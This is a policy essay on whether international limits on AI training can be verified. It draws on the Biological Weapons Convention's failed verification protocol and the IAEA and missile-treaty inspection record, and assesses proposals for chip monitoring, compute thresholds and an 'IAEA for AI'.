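| One H100 running for a year | 9.6 years | 2.6 years |

These figures are extrapolations that assume a violator has access to the best methods. The gap between the two columns shows how uncertain the pace is, but even the slower rate would be a serious problem for a permanent limit.

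Both Baker and Shavit anticipated this. Baker says in a footnote that states should ideally update a limit on computing as methods improve, and Shavit suggests gradually adjusting the checks to catch smaller runs. If the limit fell to a third of its level each year while the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold, the number of checks would increase almost eightfold each year. The 306 inspectors calculated earlier for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would increase to about 2,400 after one year.

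Barnett would also restrict research into better training methods. Inspectors might track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which he thinks is feasible because relatively few people can advance the field. But a state could hide a classified research programme, and monitoring people would be much less useful if AI systems did the research themselves. Such a rule would also shift verification from production to ideas, and chips and power stations offer little evidence of those.

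### Skill gained while a model is in use

A limit on training also assumes that a model's abilities are largely settled when training ends. But developers can now improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Inserting the word "Wait" where the s1 model's reasoning would otherwise have ended raised its competition score from 50 to 57 per cent without further training.

A developer who has trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it, or to give each copy more time on a problem. The copies can also write training examples for the next model. Enrichment has no equivalent, because once a state has its bomb material, running the centrifuges for longer doesn't make the finished weapon more powerful.

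In 2024, Scher and Thiergart focused on pretraining but warned that future agreements might also have to cover later training and use. A year later, Baker and colleagues included deployment in their proposals, but only where it occupied thousands of chips for several months. Barnett argues that if a dangerous task needs a great deal of computing, only large sites could perform it, and inspectors would already be watching those. They could look for prohibited work there or check that the chips ran only approved models. His argument does not cover a model that is dangerous even when run on a few servers.

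### Why the largest runs may still matter most

Shavit's main defence was that the most advanced abilities appear first in very large training runs. He wrote that many recent breakthroughs had come from larger models or more data, and that some skills seemed to emerge only at the largest scale. Leading companies were also buying more and more computing power, which he took as a sign that insiders expected this pattern to continue. He acknowledged that researchers disagreed intensely on this point, and that developers could often achieve a single narrow skill with much less computing power.

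The spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies also buy chips to serve their customers. The history of reasoning models fits Shavit's claim better, but it also shows how short the lead can be. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. V3, the base model for R1, took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed both V3 and R1.

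If Shavit is right about the largest runs, inspecting them would delay dangerous abilities but not prevent them for good. Sastry and colleagues accept this, suggesting that controls on computing may influence when an ability spreads rather than whether it does, and that society should use the time to prepare defences. A delay could be valuable, but it is a less ambitious aim than that of the cut-off treaty, whose ban on production would not weaken each year as enrichment became easier.

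## The Biological Weapons Convention as a warning

If verifying limits on AI training proves too difficult, states could still promise to observe the limits and trust one another to comply. They did this with biological weapons in 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention, which 187 states had joined by 2024, bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program in violation of the ban.

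### The ban and the Soviet programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and has no list of forbidden germs or machines. One laboratory can therefore comply while another with the same equipment breaks the law, depending on why they do their work. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

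An organisation called Biopreparat carried out much of the Soviet violation. It operated from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). It produced large stocks of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

An accident at a Soviet military laboratory nearly exposed the weapons work. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the laboratory and asked for an explanation in 1980, but had no right to send inspectors. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause in 1992. Two years later, American and Russian researchers showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.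 The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests had ended sooner because the two governments agreed to take measurements at the test site.

The programme became known only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Another, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. The delay of 16 years completely failed Nitze's standard, which requires a state to detect a violation in time to respond.

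### The failed protocol

In 1991 the members appointed a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The group examined 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations and inspections. It concluded in 1993 that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations might be useful. A special conference in 1994 set up a separate group, which negotiated a draft protocol that provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

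The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, its ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that a state could still hide major forbidden work in "legitimately undeclared facilities", such as a laboratory that the protocol did not require it to report. The United States also worried that inspectors would learn companies' secrets.

The protocol was thus supposedly too weak to catch cheaters and too intrusive for honest companies, and both complaints can be true. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, deterring cheating required more access than Washington would allow. More inspections would have addressed the first complaint but made the second worse.

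### The talks since 2022

The members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block its report. It aimed to finish by the end of 2025, but needed three more one-week sessions in 2026. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the members' annual meeting in December 2025 lasted only one day because Russia blocked the agenda.

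By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The agreed text included almost all of the disputed passages on what the verification talks might cover. But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that no state has to stand by the agreed parts if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

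Some of the hardest disputes were about trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some states wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insisted on their right to refuse exports. Because states must agree on the report as a whole, a dispute over exports could also stop the work on verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

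The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so the members' review conference could consider it in 2027.

Even a successful session would not create an inspectorate. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends another working group to develop verification measures. That group would report to the review conference expected in 2032, 60 years after the convention opened for signature, unless members called a special conference sooner. In August, delegates were still discussing what the new group should cover. A United Nations transcript records a proposal to include prohibited activities, the types and quantities of agents, and equipment and means of delivery.

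The convention has a support office with four full-time posts, one of them temporary. The draft would increase this to seven.

### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This looked like a major change after more than two decades of American resistance to verification, but The Trench notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan for it.

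American officials held an event on the subject in Geneva that December. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again at the end but did not connect it to AI. When an NGO representative asked how to ensure that AI-assisted verification worked, the speakers avoided the question.

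Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, argues that Trump's speech mattered more as a political signal than as a technical plan. Russia had called the proposal "brilliant", although it had spent years spreading false stories about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Fluegel suggests offering American AI tools to poorer members of the convention to keep Trump interested. He also reports that experts disagree about how useful AI would be for verification, and that none expects it to be enough by itself.

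Software could help compare records. Investigators found that shipping documents contradicted Syria's explanation for its barite purchases, and a program could look for similar contradictions in far more documents. However, it could not replace a physical inspection of a suspected laboratory, and a careful state would leave few revealing records. Members would also have to agree on who built the system and which data it used. By August 2026, when American delegates were questioning the words "legally-binding", the United States had not followed the speech with a detailed proposal for verification.

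### How AI authors used the convention

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop organised by OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, lists the Biological Weapons Convention beside the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT as a treaty with "mechanisms for third-party verification". This is wrong. The convention is the best-known example of a ban without verification, so it is not a precedent for verifying other agreements.

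The history of the Biological Weapons Convention is also a test of the workshop's proposals. Shoker and colleagues recommend confidence-building measures for AI, such as crisis hotlines, sharing reports of incidents, and "system cards", in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. They argue that voluntary measures can start small and develop into formal rules. The convention has had confidence-building measures since 1987, under which members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine factories and outbreaks of disease. Almost forty years later, these reports have not led to a verification system.

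The reports may still reduce suspicion, and they did not cause the protocol to fail. But nobody has a regular way to check them, and Shoker and colleagues concede that system cards may be just as hard for outsiders to check. The BWC Working Group's draft says such measures can complement verification but should not replace it.

Baker draws only on nuclear arms control, which can show how inspectors overcame technical problems once states had agreed to let them in. It is less suited to showing how often states fail to agree on inspections, as they did in the biological talks.

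A year later, Wasil and colleagues made the convention one of five case studies for AI governance. The others were the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. They conclude that verification is essential and that states will accept more transparency if they think the danger is greater. They also note that the United States rejected the biological protocol partly to protect commercial secrets.

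The history suggests three lessons for an AI treaty:

- A ban without verification invites cheating.
- A gap left when states sign a treaty is hard to close later.
- States cannot verify some dual-use technologies at an acceptable cost.

### Does a ban without verification invite cheating?

Wasil and colleagues say the convention failed to detect the Soviet programme because it had no robust verification and relied on states to report on themselves. This is a fair account of why the violation lasted so long, but it is less clear that the lack of inspections caused it, since the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before the treaty. Alibek later recalled that Soviet weapons scientists had not believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. If so, the lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which could not prove that it was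 keeping its word.

Inspections do not guarantee compliance either. Several states built secret nuclear facilities while under IAEA safeguards, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five agreements are also too few to separate the effect of verification from that of politics. States that have some trust in each other, or that greatly fear a weapon, may be more willing both to accept inspectors and to comply.

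Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. He may be right, but this is also hard to check, because without inspections the treaty provides no means of finding and counting violations.

The Soviet case therefore supports the narrower claim that, without verification, a determined government can cheat for many years at little risk. This would matter more for AI. CNAS observed that states have found it easier to give up weapons of limited use to them. Advanced AI models are valuable to armies, companies and scientists, so governments would be much more tempted to break a promise to forgo them than a promise to forgo anthrax.

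### How hard is it to close a gap later?

The Biological Weapons Convention has a discouraging record on verification. Its members took 19 years to begin a formal study of it, and the United States rejected the draft protocol ten years later. Bencini calls what followed a 21-year deadlock.

Yet nuclear safeguards did expand after states had signed the NPT. The IAEA already had inspectors, a budget and agreements with individual states when Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, and each state could adopt the Additional Protocol without waiting for all the others. The biological convention had no inspectorate to strengthen, and its negotiators needed consensus. The difference suggests that a treaty can begin with weak verification if it also creates an organisation that can improve it. Annual reports to an office of four people would not meet this condition, but Baker's idea of a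 limited first inspection system that states could expand would.

Insisting on verification from the start can also delay a treaty. The negotiators of the chemical convention obtained inspections, but their treaty was not ready until 1993, 21 years after the biological one. In the meantime, there was no ban on making chemical weapons comparable to the ban on biological ones. The value of an early, unverified commitment depends on how much it restrains states before anyone can check compliance, and on whether it reduces the pressure to agree on inspections.

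For AI, some gaps in verification would shrink while states negotiated, but others would not. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips that exist today will make up about 6 per cent of the total in three years. An inspectorate that started registering new chips late could still cover most of the world's capacity, though today's unregistered chips would remain. Old model weights would be a more permanent gap, since nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted.

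These differences favour starting early, even with a modest system. States could begin with a register of new chips and a small inspectorate while they argued about how to examine training runs. They might also keep the technical rules separate from trade disputes, so that a disagreement about chip exports could not block improvements to inspections.

### When is verification too costly?

Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly think true verification of the Biological Weapons Convention may be impossible. Equipment that makes medicines can also make weapons, so an observer cannot immediately tell which it is being used for. If AI presents the same problem, building an inspectorate early might waste money, expose secrets and create false confidence.

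A technology can have peaceful uses and still be verifiable. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers commercial plants that handle chemicals used in both everyday goods and weapons, and nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant has and how enriched it is.

Living organisms are much harder to count than nuclear material. With enough nutrients, a bacterium that divides every half hour can have a million descendants within ten hours, so an inventory like the one taken at a nuclear plant would not balance. Even a small sample can matter, and an inspector who finds a permitted organism may still have to judge why the laboratory is growing it.

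The American decision to reject the protocol in 2001 is weak evidence that these problems are insoluble. The protocol never came into use, so nobody found out how many violations it would have detected or how many secrets it would have revealed. The BWC Working Group's draft encourages members to try out verification measures with industry and report the results. Similar trials at data centres could test inspection measures for AI before governments decide whether inspection is workable.

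The old conflict between verification and secrecy also remains in the draft. It calls for credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance, but also for measures that respect national security and intellectual property. A trial could show states what a given level of access would achieve, but it cannot settle how much secrecy they should give up, because that depends on how dangerous they think the weapon is.

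### Laboratory or nuclear plant?

AI has features of both fields, and the balance changes with the size of the project.

| | Nuclear enrichment plant | Biological laboratory | Large training run | Small model or small fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Thousands of specialised centrifuges | Ordinary equipment that also makes medicines | Thousands of AI chips, also used for other work | A few chips |
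| Product | Uranium, which cannot multiply | Organisms, which can | Weights, which anyone can copy | Weights, which anyone can copy |
| Sign of a violation | Measurable enrichment | Often the purpose of the work | Size of the run, or the model's skills | Usually the model's skills or purpose |

A large training run resembles a nuclear plant, but the weights it produces are more like a germ culture, since one copy is enough to make more.

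The Soviet programme is a warning against relying on a secret project's size alone to expose it. With 50,000 employees over 16 years, it might have accumulated as many as 800,000 person-years of work before Pasechnik defected and exposed it. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 500 people working for three years would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of producing an informant. The estimate is crude, because the Soviet Union restricted travel and many employees probably knew little about the weapons. But it suggests that informants would be a poor substitute for inspections in a closed state.

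A large data centre could similarly hide its work without concealing the building if outsiders had no right to examine the chips and could not tell a forbidden model from a permitted one. Inspectors could detect violations more easily if the treaty limited something they could measure, such as the number of chips or the size of training runs. A ban on training models "for harmful purposes" would repeat the main difficulty of the biological convention, even if it covered only the world's largest data centres.

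Small models resemble laboratories much more closely. No satellite or electricity meter could pick out a fine-tuning job as small as the one that produced s1. Shoker and colleagues warned in 2023 that controls on hardware were probably not enough to prevent misuse, because of fine-tuning, better algorithms and freely available models. The argument that verification is too burdensome is strong for these systems, since inspectors would have to search ordinary offices and homes.

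Projects can also move from one category to the other. Negotiators worked on the failed biological protocol for more than six years. Suppose an AI treaty took six years to negotiate, and the computing needed for a given level of skill fell threefold each year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites in *The Closing Window*. Training a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. A hundred H100s in 13 servers could do that in about 200 days.

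## Does the nuclear record show that AI verification is manageable?

The biological talks show that states can fail to agree on any verification. In April 2023, Baker drew a more hopeful lesson, which he called "qualified optimism", from nuclear arms control. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

Baker begins with the record of three kinds of nuclear verification: IAEA safeguards, inspections under the missile treaties, and the sensors that detect nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system of each kind has had no known major failure. He then identifies three main obstacles to similar checks on AI chips: states and companies would fear exposing their secrets, the checks would cost money and use computing time, and inspectors would lack legal powers and precedents. He argues that, with enough preparation, each obstacle would be no worse than one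 that some successful nuclear system had already overcome.

To prepare, he says, researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and states would have to set up a limited inspection system early and make it easy to extend. He does not claim that states will want an agreement.

### A clean record with few tests

Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while non-nuclear members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. None acquired a weapon while still a member. But nearly all of these attempts took place under the older safeguards, which repeatedly missed secret facilities. The stronger system, which includes an Additional Protocol, has a clean record, but Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that seems to have pursued a weapon under it. The protocol may have deterred others, or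 few others may have wanted a bomb.

Verification of the missile treaties has also rarely been tested. Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating under INF, START and New START. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that INF banned, about five years after Russia had begun to develop it. By 2019 Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of them, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's intermediate-range force before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. However, INF inspections had ended in 2001, so this case is better evidence about satellites and spying than about inspections.

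The test ban's sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But North Korea had never signed the treaty and announced the tests itself, so the sensors did not have to detect an explosion that a state was trying to hide.

Detecting three out of three violations is weak evidence that a verification system is reliable, because a system that detects only half of all serious violations would still have a one in eight chance of detecting all three.

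There may also be failures that nobody knows about. Baker thinks there are probably few, because a bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, and because new governments often reveal their predecessors' programmes. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. This reasoning is less convincing for AI, because a state could use a forbidden model for cyberattacks or weapons research without telling anyone. A long period without known violations would therefore be weaker evidence that an AI inspectorate was working.

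The IAEA also owes much of its success in finding secret sites to tips from national intelligence agencies. Iran disclosed its enrichment plant at Fordow shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because it had learned that their intelligence agencies had found the plant. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors special powers after a war. An AI inspectorate with the IAEA's rules would therefore need governments able to find hidden data centres and willing to share what they knew.

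### Secrets and costs

On secrecy, Baker has good evidence that states will let inspectors near sensitive sites and technology. Nearly all states report where their nuclear plants are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were. States have accepted cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs. The IAEA said in 1998 that there had been no substantiated leak of its safeguards information since 1970.

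These precedents suggest that states could agree to reveal where their data centres are and let inspectors in. They are less helpful for the next step, checking training transcripts, which involves the developer's data and weights. Baker assumes that researchers will have found a way to protect the data and weights, so his conclusion depends on the success of that research, which cannot be predicted from nuclear history.

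His cost estimates are reassuring about the inspections themselves. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while various estimates put the number of large data centres in the world at 100 to 1,000. Baker also estimated the cost of interruptions:

- Nuclear power sales make up about 0.4 per cent of the world's economic output. If each plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is about 0.002 per cent of world output.
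- For AI, he assumed that checking one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. He also assumed, to be very cautious, that AI chips produced the world's entire output. The loss would still be only about 0.006 per cent.

Baker treats costs as roughly similar to the IAEA's if they are less than ten times as large, and his estimate for AI inspections is well below that limit. But the estimate excludes the cost of making chips record their work. If Shavit's snapshots took up 1 per cent of an owner's computing time, as in the earlier example of 10,000 chips, the loss would be about 160 times Baker's estimate for inspections. Baker acknowledges these costs separately and says that research "could theoretically" reduce them enough.

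### How weak systems became strong

Baker proposes starting small to address the lack of law and precedent. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. They expanded in the 1960s to all declared nuclear facilities in a state, and in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's programme, to undeclared ones. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, states would at first have regarded unannounced inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". Washington and Moscow also moved gradually, from satellite monitoring to inspecting intermediate-range missiles and then long-range ones.

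The pace of safeguards reform in the 1990s depended heavily on the legal route. The IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, but others needed ratification by each state and took years longer. By June 2023, 26 years after the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol, 141 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. This is why Baker wants the first AI inspectorate to have flexible powers from the beginning.

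Reciprocity helped too. Many states feared that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, since the nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept them. The nuclear-weapon states eased this concern by volunteering to open their own commercial plants to IAEA inspection. The countries with the most AI chips might have to make a similar offer before others would join a treaty.

Because Baker starts with the strongest verification systems, his finding that all of them grew out of weaker ones does not show that weak systems usually become strong. The Biological Weapons Convention started without inspections and still has none. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, which further limited American and Russian warheads, had no verification measures of its own, although it came after START. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify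 Russian compliance with it once START's inspections ended.

The gradual route also took more than 30 years to get from inspecting research reactors to the Additional Protocol. A 2023 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggested that AI regulators could learn from the IAEA and avoid decades of back and forth.

### What nuclear inspectors never had to check

Baker acknowledges several differences between AI and nuclear verification. The production of advanced chips is much more concentrated than the production of uranium and nuclear equipment, which favours AI verification. But AI leaves no particles for inspectors to collect, and some of its dangers were still speculative in 2023, whereas everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do.

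The most important difference is that AI inspectors may have to detect a violation from limited access to code, chips or a model. Nuclear inspectors have never had to verify how a state uses its computers, and Baker finds "no obvious analogues" in their work. He is also unsure whether inspectors could verify AI rules while seeing as little valuable information as they would like.

Baker replies that the technical problems in Shavit's design are mostly about making verification private and efficient rather than possible. That is too optimistic about training transcripts. Shavit had no proven way to stop a determined owner from forging a transcript, and forgery would be a problem even if the owner let inspectors read everything.

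Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts on both sides can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will behave harmfully. They judge that methods for studying what goes on inside models do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. This objection applies much more strongly to rules about a model's behaviour than to a limit on chips, which inspectors can count.

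### Several obstacles at once

Baker calls an obstacle manageable if at least one nuclear verification system succeeded despite an equally difficult obstacle. His precedents for secrecy and cost can therefore come from different treaties. No single nuclear system had to deal with everything an AI agreement might require.

| What an AI agreement might need | Nuclear precedent | Limit of the precedent |
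|---|---|---|
| Rival powers reveal sensitive sites | INF, START and New START | Inspectors visited only declared sites |
| Inspectors enter private companies' plants | Standard IAEA safeguards | The United States, Russia and China have no duty to accept them |
| Inspectors follow up suspicions elsewhere | Additional Protocols | Few secret programmes have tested them |
| Sensors detect violations from a distance | Test ban monitoring | An explosion is much easier to detect than a training run |

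An American inspector in a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese inspector in an American one, could face several of these difficulties at once. The building might belong to a private company, hold customers' data and be used for military work.

States could be likely to overcome each of Baker's three obstacles and still be unlikely to overcome all of them. If they had a 70 per cent chance of overcoming each one, and the chances were independent, they would have only a 34 per cent chance of overcoming all three. Solving one problem can also make another worse. A neutral cluster, for instance, protects the developer's secrets but adds to the cost and slows the checks.

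But the chances are probably not independent. A government alarmed enough to pay for inspections would probably also be willing to change its laws. And if states began with a limited system, as Baker advises, they would not have to solve every problem at once.

### Did it take a crisis?

Baker traces the start of serious nuclear arms control to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, quoting Roland Timerbaev, a diplomat who helped negotiate the NPT, as saying that talks "began in earnest" only afterward. Baker thought in 2023 that states would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI, then a fairly low priority, but that this might change as the dangers became more pressing.

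Baker and colleagues returned to the question in 2025, suggesting that a terrorist attack using AI, a narrowly avoided disaster or alarming experimental results might have a similar effect. As precedents, they cited the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rival governments cooperated fairly quickly.

The nuclear record only partly supports this. States founded the IAEA in 1957, five years before the Cuban missile crisis, though the historian Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that this was also a tense time in the Cold War. Fear led to agreements much sooner than it led to inspections. The 1963 test ban did not provide for inspections, the IAEA began comprehensive safeguards only in the early 1970s, and American and Soviet inspectors did not start visiting each other's missile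 sites until 1988.

A ten-year delay would be very damaging for AI verification. Even if the computing needed to match a given model fell only threefold each year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, it would shrink almost 60,000-fold in that time. If states are likely to act only after a scare, researchers have to develop the inspection methods before one happens. This is a better argument for Baker's preparations than the clean record of nuclear inspections.

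### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Soon after Baker's study, OpenAI's leaders popularized the nuclear comparison. Speaking before the US Senate in May 2023, Sam Altman praised the IAEA as a precedent. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he and two other founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" that spring, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Several nuclear policy specialists objected within weeks.

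Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act collectively only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. He added that nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world, so researchers should first identify the possible paths. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises two of his other objections, that private companies dominate AI and that an intangible technology is harder to safeguard than nuclear material.

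In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued mainly that nuclear weapons require special materials that leave detectable traces, whereas AI is essentially software and increasingly available for anyone to download. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that talk of such a risk distracted from harms AI was already causing, especially to minorities and people in developing countries.

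They suggested two other models: a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which could require audits and staged releases of AI products, and an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which could collect evidence for governments. A scientific panel might help with Stewart's problem, because it could show governments where they agreed about the danger. But neither model would let one state find out whether another was secretly breaking an agreement, which is the problem the nuclear comparison was meant to address.

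The critics also disagreed about the IAEA. Afina and Lewis called its safeguards extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that the IAEA model had already failed. Baker's evidence fits neither view well, because the agency was much better at monitoring declared plants than at finding secret ones.

Defenders of the comparison answer that an AI agency would inspect chips, which are tangible. In June 2025, Miles Brundage argued in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones because the world has only one TSMC and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Afina and Lewis had acknowledged that training can require supercomputers and heavy investment. Their objection is therefore much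 weaker against an agency that monitors large training runs than against one that tries to control finished models.

Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, recognised the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm". This was a step towards the consensus Stewart wanted about the threat, although a government gives up much less by signing a statement than by admitting inspectors.

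Brundage also conceded that good verification can establish the facts but cannot make governments agree on what to do about them. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran in 2025, he wrote, yet the country was being bombed.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that the nuclear comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This is a fair objection to a single agency to govern all of AI, but it has less force against the proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, where each country would regulate its own developers and the international agency would harmonise and monitor the national rules.

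### How ready the tools are

Later researchers asked more directly which AI agreements states could verify, and how soon. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent layers of checks. The three technical layers are the chips' own security features, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence, and staff interviews. In principle, a complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself.

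The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues warn that the effectiveness of these layers is unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The technical layers would depend less on loyalty, but a state could probably evade them until researchers made substantial progress. So the checks available soonest would be least reliable against a small, secret project in a closed state.

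In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement. They deliberately chose difficult assumptions, for example that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that training methods might improve rapidly.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
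|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

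The "yes" for data centres is a forecast that depends on governments funding the work. One version would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified, much like the neutral cluster Shavit proposed. Weapons received a low rating, although Mittelsteadt had started with drones in 2021. Harack and colleagues think that weapons combine technical difficulties with the greatest political sensitivity, so when researchers later moved from drones to data centres, they also moved to an easier problem.

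According to both 2025 studies, verifying compliance with rules for large data centres is possible but not yet practical. The studies are not fully independent, because Brundage worked on both and also supports an "IAEA for AI".

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no side on whether the world needs such an agency. She examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme, usually about once a year, by comparing the state's own reports with inspection results and other information. She discusses three in detail:

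- **A database of public information** rates high. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reporting** rates medium. AI companies already publish some information about their models, but they would have to agree to publish more.
- **Inventories of hardware** rate low, because no international body has the power to demand them.

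The ratings are her judgements of feasibility and do not measure how many violations each tool would catch. The database is easy to build because it needs no access, but for the same reason it would miss whatever a government managed to keep secret. A list of chips would be technically simple, but nobody has the authority to require one, so Baker's third obstacle, the lack of law and precedent, matters more here than any shortage of technology.

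The two leading AI powers have taken only a small step towards filling that gap. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese announcement did not mention verification.

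Baker's first step was a working inspection system, however incomplete, with powers that states could extend. A trial inspection of one data centre in each country would be much closer to that than a dialogue. An incident channel could still help prevent a misunderstanding, and regular talks could eventually turn to inspections.
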